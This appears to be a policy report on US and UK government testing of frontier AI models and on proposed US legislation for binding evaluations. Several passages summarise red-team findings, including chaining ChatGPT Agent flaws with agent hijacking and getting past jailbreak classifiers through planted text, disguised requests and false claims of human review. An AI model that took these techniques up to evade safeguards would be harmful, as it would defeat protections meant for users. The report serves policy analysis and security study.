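### What the 2025 tests found and changed

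Most of what the public knows about CAISI's tests in 2025 comes from posts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on September 12. In a statement of three short paragraphs on September 25, NIST credited CAISI's research with concrete security improvements and referred readers to the companies for details. The parties with the most reason to praise the partnership therefore wrote nearly all of the evidence for it. Still, both posts describe specific and rather embarrassing faults in the companies' own products, which makes them more believable than general praise.

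CAISI's clearest success was finding two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that early access helped CAISI's staff understand how the system was built, and that they later attacked the released version. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used the flaws to take control of the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites where that person had logged in.

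At first, CAISI's staff thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Building it took knowledge of both ordinary computer security and machine learning. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of receiving the report.

The test quickly led to a change in a safeguard. It did not affect the release date, because the red teaming that OpenAI describes took place after the launch. Early access prepared CAISI's team for that work, but the flaws do not seem to have been found while OpenAI could still have held the product back.

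OpenAI's post also describes a long test of its safeguards against biological misuse, which began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The post credits this work to UK AISI, not CAISI. UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded with product fixes, better enforcement and extra training for its classifiers. NIST's statement mentions UK AISI only as a partner in CAISI's work, so someone who read only that statement could easily credit CAISI with the biological testing as well.

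According to Anthropic, CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are designed to detect jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. They found that planted text could mislead early versions, that disguised or broken-up requests could get through, and that an automated system could turn a weak attack into a strong one. Several of the attacks were universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests.

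Anthropic patched the weakness involving planted text and improved its detection of disguised requests. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards, reasoning that a patch would stop only that attack. This is the largest change that either company attributes to government testers in 2025. Anthropic does not separate the two institutes' contributions, so CAISI's share is unknown.

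| Test | Testers | Finding | What visibly changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, late 2024 | US and UK institutes | Roughly level with older models | Nothing |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | CAISI | Two flaws that could be combined into a working attack | Safeguard, within one business day |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, from May 2025 | UK AISI | More than a dozen vulnerability reports | Safeguards |
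| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI | Several ways past the classifiers, some of them universal | Safeguards, including a redesign |
| OpenAI models' cyber and chemical-biological capabilities, 2024–25 | CAISI | Unpublished | Nothing |

Neither company mentions postponing a release because of a test. Outsiders might not have noticed a postponement, since developers rarely announce their schedules in advance, but a company that wanted to show that it took the testing seriously would have had good reason to mention one.

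All of the documented changes followed from tests of whether an attacker could get past a product's protections, not from tests of whether the model could help someone build a weapon. A flaw in a safeguard matters mainly when the model it protects has dangerous capabilities, and the public record for 2025 contains almost no findings about those. OpenAI writes that CAISI had been evaluating its models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year, but its post gives no results. Anthropic's September post also does not report what government institutes found in their chemical tests of its models.

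Both companies also gave testers help that a criminal would not have. OpenAI notes that it let UK AISI see the internal reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. By the end of the work, finding a universal attack took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned. The number of vulnerabilities is therefore a better measure of the testers' thoroughness than of the public's exposure.

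The public record from 2026 is less favourable to CAISI. Transformer reports that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer flaws or concentrated on capabilities, or somebody may have chosen not to publish its findings.

### What CAISI has published

The American and British institutes jointly published two reports in late 2024, one in November on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other on o1. The o1 report contained scores, comparisons with named competitors and warnings about the method, and came with a longer technical report. But UK AISI chose not to publish its findings on o1's biological capabilities.

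In September 2025, CAISI published only a brief statement about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and left the details to the companies. Five days later, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with "shortcomings and risks" in the headline. A second evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, followed on May 1, 2026. According to Nextgov/FCW, CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model lagged in accuracy, security and cost. American models appear in this work only as the standard of comparison. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises CAISI for showing the public how leading Chinese models compare with American ones.

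Access explains part of the difference. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open models, so CAISI can test them without an agreement and has no confidential information to protect. CAISI gets an unreleased American model only if its developer agrees to share it, and a damaging public report might make the developer less willing next time. Businesses deciding whether to use a Chinese model also need a public warning, while a company with a security flaw needs to be told privately, at least until it has fixed the flaw. This is a good reason to delay publishing a vulnerability, but a weaker reason to withhold a capability score, which is of little use to an attacker.

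In its May 2026 announcement, NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. If CAISI did all of them after the August 2024 agreements, it averaged about two a month. NIST did not name the models or explain what it counts as an evaluation, so running one question set in an afternoon and a month of work by several agencies might each count as one. The total also covers part of 2026, so it does not show how many evaluations took place in 2025. If it includes the evaluations behind both joint reports from 2024, at most one in twenty led to a detailed government report on an American model.

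Publication became harder still in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented that month's executive order, which gave the NSA a leading role in testing. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing that published findings help other researchers.

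The pause was not quite complete. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, a week after the Journal's report. Either the pause did not apply to Chinese models or officials made an exception for this one. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

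### Staff and money

CAISI is small for the number of models it has to follow. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million and the British budget at almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explains why the CAISI figures differ. For the 2026 fiscal year, CAISI had a $10 million appropriation plus about half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund.

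Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, without giving either number. IFP's cost model puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for roughly 43 CAISI employees at most, leaving nothing for computing or contractors. Transformer describes CAISI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment research at OpenAI.

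Testing a model well takes skilled evaluators a lot of time. IFP points out that they may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem properly, stumbled on the answer by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. They also have to try different tools and set-ups, as the o1 testers did, before they can be confident they have seen the best a model can do. With a few dozen people doing two evaluations a month, CAISI must have kept some of its 40 evaluations fairly narrow.

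The same people also have other work. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) lists a project on standards for AI agents, a partnership with the General Services Administration (the government's purchasing agency), and another with the nonprofit OpenMined on evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential. IFP estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan, and $26 million for a limited version that could run basic evaluations.

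The administration has asked for roughly the smaller amount. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI could benefit from more resources, FedScoop reported. The fiscal 2027 budget request would raise CAISI's funding to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million, apparently because it includes about $1 million of general adjustments to NIST's AI budget. The request would also pay for 34 new posts in NIST's AI work and set aside $5 million for research on frontier models and for publishing evaluations of them. It dates from April, however, two months before the reported pause.

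Congress had not settled the matter by the summer. A House bill would authorise $20 million and write CAISI's duties into law for the first time, but Transformer notes that a House spending ceiling kept its sponsors from proposing more. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months in the job. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre in the meantime, and in November it still had no permanent head.

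## The case for handling weapons-relevant findings through security cooperation

Developers, officials and some outside analysts see advantages in handling dangerous-capability findings through voluntary cooperation, even with an office as small as CAISI. They argue that federal agencies know things companies don't, that publishing a finding can help an attacker, that cooperation keeps up with new models, and that companies talk more frankly to an agency that cannot fine them. Not all of them oppose regulation, and advocates of stronger federal rules use some of the same arguments.

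### Expertise and secrets

Marina Favaro, Anthropic's national security policy lead, told Axios in November 2024 that industry leads in building frontier models but the government has "unique expertise" for evaluating certain national-security risks. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, called her agency "uniquely situated" to support such work. The case for security cooperation is most convincing for nuclear weapons, because the law on Restricted Data keeps a company from checking a model's answers by itself. A new AI regulator would face the same barrier until it had staff with security clearances, weapons physicists and a secure place for them to work.

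Elizabeth Kelly, CAISI's first director, made a broader version of the argument at an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank (transcribed in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024). She said her office could draw on the defence and intelligence agencies for cyber risks and on the homeland security, health and energy departments for biological ones. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, used the point against state regulation in a letter to California's governor, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025). He argued that federal bodies could carry out tests "that a state simply cannot do", because the work requires sensitive information and national-security expertise.

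Outside the nuclear field, the government's advantage is often skill rather than classified information. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent drew on a rare mix of skills, but nothing about that mix is classified, and a good private team might have found the same flaws.

The expertise argument is strong support for having NNSA and similar agencies do the testing, but much weaker support for letting companies refuse it. Congress could require developers to submit their models, and the same physicists would still question them in the same secure rooms. Senator Maria Cantwell started from a similar premise in 2026 when she argued for a strong federal testing system. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, she wanted the national laboratories and experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security to take the lead.

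### What an attacker could learn from a published finding

An information hazard is true information that could help someone do harm. The Frontier Model Forum applies the term to publications on AI and nuclear threats, and also warns of "attention hazards", which arise when a publication alerts people to a danger they might otherwise have overlooked. A full red-teaming report could create both. Suppose experts spent three months working out which of a model's answers about growing a pathogen were correct. Their notes would save an attacker those three months, and the transcripts would show which wordings got past the model's refusals.

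How long a finding stays dangerous depends on what it reveals. A flaw in a safeguard is most dangerous before the company fixes it, and describing it in general terms afterwards may help other developers. In September 2025, for instance, Anthropic disclosed a flaw it had already patched, which had let testers bypass a classifier by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the text. Accurate advice about making a weapon stays dangerous much longer, because the physics and biology don't change.

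This is a good reason to withhold the details from the public, but not the conclusion. An agency could announce that it had tested a model in March, that the model gave novices much more help than public sources, and that the developer had added monitoring before release. An attacker would learn almost nothing technical from that. Anthropic published a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons, so it evidently did not consider the conclusion too hazardous to release.

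Publishing even a bare verdict carries some risk. Naming a model that has crossed a capability threshold shows people seeking weapons which product to try, and a series of verdicts might show them that an older model with weaker safeguards is good enough. If NNSA published only reassuring verdicts, readers would infer that a missing one was bad. An agency could reduce these problems by reporting on a fixed schedule, using broad categories and waiting until the developer had strengthened its safeguards. Withholding a verdict permanently seems justified only where the verdict itself would reveal something classified.

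Anthropic (2026) proposed a similar division in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. Developers could remove material from public risk reports to protect public safety or national security, but would have to note the nature of each redaction. Readers should still be able "to reach a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone with all the information. An independent evaluator would see the full report and publish an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate.

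Developers can also share findings with a limited audience. Anthropic told Axios in 2024 that it planned to share what it learned from the NNSA pilot with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could do their own testing.

### Keeping up with new models

Kelly said one reason her institute was "not a regulatory organization" was that it had to be nimble to keep up with AI development. NIST made a similar point in May 2026, writing that CAISI's agreements were flexible enough to allow a rapid response to further advances. Some evidence supports this argument. NNSA began testing Claude before any presidential memorandum assigned it such work. In 2026 the government also moved quickly on a voluntary scheme for cyber risks. The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a framework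 for covered frontier models, those that the NSA judges to pass a classified threshold of cyber capability. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. Gioino (2026) reports in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that by August 4 the framework was finished and the White House was meeting AI companies to discuss it.

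Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. In written testimony to a House subcommittee that June, he argued for using existing channels, saying that building on trusted relationships would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch" (Meserole, 2026). He added that he was not advocating any specific policy.

His testimony also shows how fast a fixed test can go out of date. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking challenges. If Congress had written CyBench into law in 2025, the test could no longer have measured improvement in the best model by the following spring. Partners can replace an outdated test without amending a law, and they can change their methods mid-project. When the British institute tested OpenAI's biological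 safeguards in 2025, the two met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations in response to the results. OpenAI concluded that continuing work of this kind can yield more than a single evaluation before release.

But a statute can require a company to assess a danger and report the result while leaving the method to an agency or the company, much as Biden's 2023 order did. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026 and lets developers decide how to implement their safety measures. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) praised the law for including incident reporting while "preserving flexibility". Anthropic's federal proposal would have an agency review, at least once a year, which developers the rules cover.

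Speed is therefore a better argument for starting with cooperation than for relying on it alone. By the end of 2025 the main partnerships were well over a year old, long enough for Congress to have considered what should follow them. Quick testing also does not guarantee that decision-makers hear about the results. Meserole told the subcommittee that policymakers had been relatively unaware of how AI's cyber capabilities were developing, although the trend had been visible for nearly two years and many developers already had voluntary channels to the government. He took this as a reason to strengthen the channels, but it is also evidence that they had not worked especially well.

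### Candour and the example of aviation

Companies that expect a fine or a lawsuit have good reason to let their lawyers decide what an agency sees. Under the voluntary agreements, Anthropic gave government testers much more than a cautious lawyer might have wanted, including the specific requests its policies prohibit, and was in touch with them daily at critical stages.

Aviation has the best-known system based on this idea. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* traces it to a plane that crashed into a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Investigators found that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the instruction in the same way and barely missed the mountain. That airline quickly warned its own pilots, but nobody told the other airlines. An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake by fixing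 a weakness in its own safeguards without warning competitors whose models share it.

The government and the industry responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA, which regulates US aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others voluntarily report incidents to NASA, and the FAA offers them limited immunity. NASA removes the names of people and companies before using the reports to look for wider problems. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes reporting that he had flown through the corner of restricted airspace. Another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction to "remain clear", so he thought he had permission to enter. Without his report, the authorities might never have learned why it happened.

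CAISI resembles NASA in one important respect, since it is a public body with technical skill and no power to punish. The likeness fails in several others:

- The aviation system protects individuals who make inadvertent mistakes. An AI developer is a company making deliberate decisions about a product, and legislators would probably be more reluctant to give it immunity.
- NASA can hide one airline among many. With only a handful of frontier developers, a report about a new model's abilities would often identify its maker even without a name.
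- NASA's reports are confidential but its lessons are public, through a database and bulletins open to every pilot. NNSA's findings about Claude have produced no comparable public lessons.
- Controllers and radar operators can see an aircraft stray without anyone reporting it, as a reader pointed out in reply to Accascina. A government agency has no such view of an unreleased model.

The largest difference is that the aviation reporting system operates alongside binding law. NASA (2021) stresses that the system is not meant for accountability or enforcement. It doesn't need to be, because the FAA enforces the rules and federal investigators examine crashes. Limited immunity is useful to pilots only because they could otherwise face a penalty. In 2025 AI developers had no federal reporting duty that an agency could agree to relax, so aviation is a better precedent for adding confidential reporting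 to regulation than for replacing regulation with it.

A law can also make companies more candid. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some liability when they share threat information, exempts that information from public-records laws and gives the companies antitrust protection. IT-ISAC, through which technology companies exchange such information, credits these protections with accelerating the exchange. This suggests that companies value legal certainty, but it does not prove that compulsory reporting would produce equally frank reports, because IT-ISAC has an interest in keeping the protections and sharing under the Act is voluntary. Even these protections were due to end on September 30, 2026 unless renewed, according to Global Finance's *Cybersecurity Data Sharing Faces Liability Deadline* (2026). Meserole asked Congress for similar clarity about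 when the public might obtain information that AI companies give agencies voluntarily. If developers were still unsure about that in June 2026, the absence of a law may have made some of them less open.

Anthropic's 2026 framework proposes reporting that is both mandatory and confidential. Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a federal agency, and the reports would be exempt from public-records laws. Penalties would apply to companies that failed to report or lied, so an honest report would not by itself lead to a fine. The framework also proposes legal protection for sharing intelligence about CBRN threats.

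The remaining part of the candour argument is that a duty to report results may discourage a company from looking for them. If a developer must disclose every alarming test result, it can run fewer tests or choose easier ones. A law could require certain tests, but it could not easily make engineers share a half-formed worry with a government colleague. To address this, the Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary hub for AI incidents, inspired partly by the aviation system. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, instead recommends compulsory reports for certain incidents and voluntary ones for the rest. The hybrid seems better suited to dangerous capabilities, because a purely voluntary system is most likely to miss the findings a company would most like to keep quiet.

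### Instead of law, or alongside it

In August 2025 OpenAI wanted federal cooperation to replace state requirements. Lehane asked California to treat a developer as compliant with its rules if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. A company could then have satisfied the state by signing an agreement with CAISI, apparently without having to report its own findings to anyone. Lehane was willing to accept the European code, which is tied to a binding law, but he warned that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies and help their Chinese competitors.

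A year later, OpenAI's position had shifted. *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026) reports that the company endorsed four California bills on September 9, 2026, including one on independent risk assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. The administration remained closer to the original view. Lutnick's 2025 statement had presented CAISI as an alternative to regulation, and the White House specified in its June 2026 order that the section on frontier models did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

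Anthropic supported both security cooperation and legislation throughout. Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53 on September 8, within weeks of announcing the nuclear classifier and four days before it publicly praised its work with CAISI. It preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for Washington to agree. It published a plan for complying with the California law that December. The plan covered nuclear, biological and cyber risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In June 2026 the company went further in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calling transparency alone "no longer sufficient" and asking for legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases. Its praise for the partnerships is therefore poor evidence that it considers them enough.

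Anthropic's federal proposal, however, would require developers to test for and report publicly on only four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Unless the government later added nuclear weapons, Anthropic's findings in that field, where it has worked most closely with a federal agency, would still depend on voluntary cooperation.

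## The case for binding and public rules

In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service noted that the Commerce Department's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not include every frontier developer. It left lawmakers to decide whether to require tests before release. It quoted NIST's 2024 announcement to describe the agreements, so Congress's own analysts may have had little more information about them than the public did.

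Supporters of binding rules also point out that no agency could use the agreements to hold back a model because of a test result, and that CAISI, which did the testing, had the job of helping the industry it examined. But binding rules wouldn't necessarily make results public, since a law could require testing and keep every result secret. Voluntary testing can also lead to publication, as it did in 2024 with a detailed report on OpenAI's o1.

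### What a voluntary arrangement cannot guarantee

A company can decline to take part, or leave after an embarrassing result. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) wanted the law to require independent monitors at all AI companies. The companies that volunteer may well be the more careful ones, in which case the government learns least about the developers it should worry about most. CAISI's agreements with three more companies in May 2026 narrowed this gap without a new law, but they could not bind developers that entered the field later.

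Testers have no power to delay a release, which matters most when they find a serious danger late. Two days before a launch, they can only try to persuade the company to wait. By 2026, however, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. This weakens the claim that officials cannot act without a new statute, but it also gives developers a reason to want one, since a statute can set out the grounds for an order, how long it lasts and how to appeal.

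One argument for publishing findings is that lawmakers need them to decide how much to spend on testing and whether to regulate. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories complained that neither lawmakers nor the public had "any meaningful insight" into what the models could do. Publication also lets outside scientists challenge a developer's method or its threshold for danger, as they can with Anthropic's biological trials but not with NNSA's nuclear-risk tests.

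The complaint about CAISI's double role has a precedent in nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and licensed its reactors until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave the licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. CAISI may have been gentler with companies in public because it needs their goodwill, but there is little direct evidence that it softened its tests, which did find serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent. One of the strictest bills of 2026 would give CAISI new powers over developers. Its sponsors evidently think the office can judge the industry once it no longer needs the industry's permission.

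### The 2025 bill for compulsory testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025, less than three weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic publicly praised their work with CAISI. The press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), said AI's risks were growing "unchecked and underreported".

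The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same general threshold as in Biden's revoked order. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would carry out classified tests, using red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and give each developer a formal report. Within 360 days, it would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

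The Energy Department was a sensible choice for weapons testing because it contains NNSA. But the bill covers much more than weapons. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes scheming, in which a model deceives its designers or operators, as well as threats to infrastructure and significant harm to civil liberties or labour markets. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario is broad enough to include any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which ordinary chatbots routinely do. The department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

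Although the bill is severe, it does not require models to pass the department's tests. Suppose a developer learns two weeks before a launch that its model greatly improves novices' plans for acquiring a pathogen. It would have to give the department this result only if officials asked for it. If the department's own tests then confirmed the danger, the developer could still release the model, because the ban applies only to companies that refuse to take part. Since the bill gives no deadline for finishing a test, officials might be able to delay a launch by declaring a company's participation incomplete, but a court could easily disagree.

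The bill also does not require the department to publish anything. The department would report mainly to Congress, which would receive a summary of the results and an update every year. The bill therefore addresses the complaint that companies can stay out, and partly addresses the complaint that lawmakers are uninformed, but it would give the public no right to the findings.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argued that the duty to provide information and the fines together made the bill a regulatory scheme in practice, and that active regulation was certain to follow. The sponsors were unlikely to object, as they wanted the test results to inform later rules.

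The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's legislative tracking page, *S. 2938*, records no action after that. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed a Hawley safety bill among several Senate bills with no timetable for a vote.

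### Three proposals in December 2026

By then the debate had largely moved on to other bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but their requirements for developers differ.

| Proposal | Who tests | What the developer must do | What the government may then do |
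|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (duties and orders as in the July text) | Licensed private verifiers | Report safety incidents and, if it is a large developer, catastrophic risks | Suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, for up to 90 days at a time |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Obtain approval before release | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Report incidents, admit the evaluators and meet federal safety standards | Block the release, halt a model in an emergency and limit how fast capabilities grow |

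Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on July 23 with support from both parties. The bill would require every frontier developer to report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control, the theft of a model's weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A test showing that a model could help someone build a weapon would not count as an incident unless harm had followed. It would instead count as evidence of catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The bill names CBRN weapons among the causes.

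Only large developers would have to report catastrophic risks, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the sponsors' guide to the July text. A company is large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The developer in the pathogen example would have to report its result if it met that test, even if it used the model only internally. A smaller company with the same result could keep it from the government, although it would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it released the model.

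The very largest developers would also have to hire an independent verifier with access to all their records. If the verifier concluded that a catastrophic risk was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting 45 days, or a final order lasting 90 days and renewable on a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to send every order to Congress. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

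The Secretary would have difficulty meeting the "imminent" standard, because officials would have to show that a high score in a planning exercise meant a present or impending risk of mass casualties. The developer could challenge them at an expedited hearing and in court. This kind of emergency power is better suited to a model that is already out of control than to the more common case of a worrying but ambiguous test result.

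Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-led the July bill, has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Unlike the July bill, the new version would not override stronger state laws, and other details may also have changed. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three proposals, with no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3, would require companies to get approval before releasing any advanced model. A doubtful result could then stop a launch without officials having to prove that an emergency was imminent. This would give the regulator the most power over releases, but every launch would depend on how quickly the regulator could decide.

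Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and later a discussion draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as a floor that states could build on, with civil penalties for violations. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before release, so they might see a dangerous result as soon as the developer did. This would leave the company little choice about what to report. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

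The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills are weak on nuclear weapons, because a private verifier without security clearances would face the same barrier as the developer. The July FRONTIER text lets verifiers subcontract specialised work but keeps them responsible for the whole assessment. A cleared subcontractor could not explain a classified result to an uncleared verifier. Government evaluators under the SAFE AI draft could more easily get NNSA's knowledge, and the 2025 Senate bill would have put the testing in the right department from the start.

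### Cost, leaks and the time it takes to make rules

The cost to the largest developers is a fairly weak objection, because the July FRONTIER text would require a permanent verifier only at companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The public cost is harder to dismiss. Chemical Facility Security News noted that the 2025 Senate bill provided no new money, so the Energy Department would have had to fund a demanding new programme from its existing budget.

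Compulsory access also gives the government more secrets to protect. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. It was writing about the voluntary scheme of June 2026, but the warning applies more strongly to the 2025 bill, under which the Energy Department could demand a model's weights. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Testing at the developer's premises, as the SAFE AI draft seems to envisage, would reduce this risk while keeping access compulsory.

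Rules also take time to write. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final regulations. The July FRONTIER text would give a new under secretary 180 days to finish several sets of rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that only a single line in the definitions establishes the post.

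A fixed threshold can be out of date before the rules are finished. The July text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires the under secretary to consider improvements in efficiency, but the office may only raise the threshold. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing, those models would fall outside the law, and the office could not lower the threshold to include them. The 2025 bill allows a new definition only if Congress passes a resolution approving it.

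Private verifiers are one answer to this problem. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, argued in an endorsement carried by Capitol Releases that freezing perfect rules "won't work" and that a competitive market of accountable verifiers would. But developers would choose and pay these verifiers, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before 2008. The July text is meant to address this by requiring verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry and ordering an annual federal review of the market.

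The shortage of testers is the most serious practical objection to compulsion. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a separate proposal for compulsory testing, wrote that such a requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". An understaffed regulator would have to delay safe models or approve dangerous ones after a hurried review. The Institute also pointed out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry. The shortage is therefore a matter of money and hiring. It also affects voluntary testing, although an untested model can still be released under a voluntary arrangement.

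A federal law could also leave the public less protected. The July FRONTIER text would have barred states from adding obligations in its field, with a clause aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which set reporting or auditing duties for developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) wrote that the draft on which the bill was based was the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it displaced so much state law. A company that supports binding rules may also want weak ones. In October, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that a draft Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

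Congress has been slow even to vote on AI bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Hashim and colleagues consider delay the SAFE AI draft's biggest problem, because most of its measures would begin 18 months after it became law. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but even if the next Congress passed the bill in its first month, most of the other duties would not apply until the summer of 2028.

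## The case that the danger or the partnership is overstated

Supporters of voluntary cooperation and supporters of binding rules mostly agree that an AI model might help someone build a weapon. Some critics doubt this, especially for nuclear weapons. Others suspect that developers exaggerate the danger, or advertise their work with security agencies, because doing so is good for business.

### Whether a larger model learns to design weapons

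Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) called the CBRN risks of AI "hypothetical". They argued that policy on these risks rests on an "unproven hypothesis" that training with more computing power gives models unforeseen new abilities. In their view, a model's abilities come from its data, and neural networks can't solve tasks that lie outside it. If they are right, a larger chatbot trained on public text still couldn't design weapons unless someone first trained it on weapons data.

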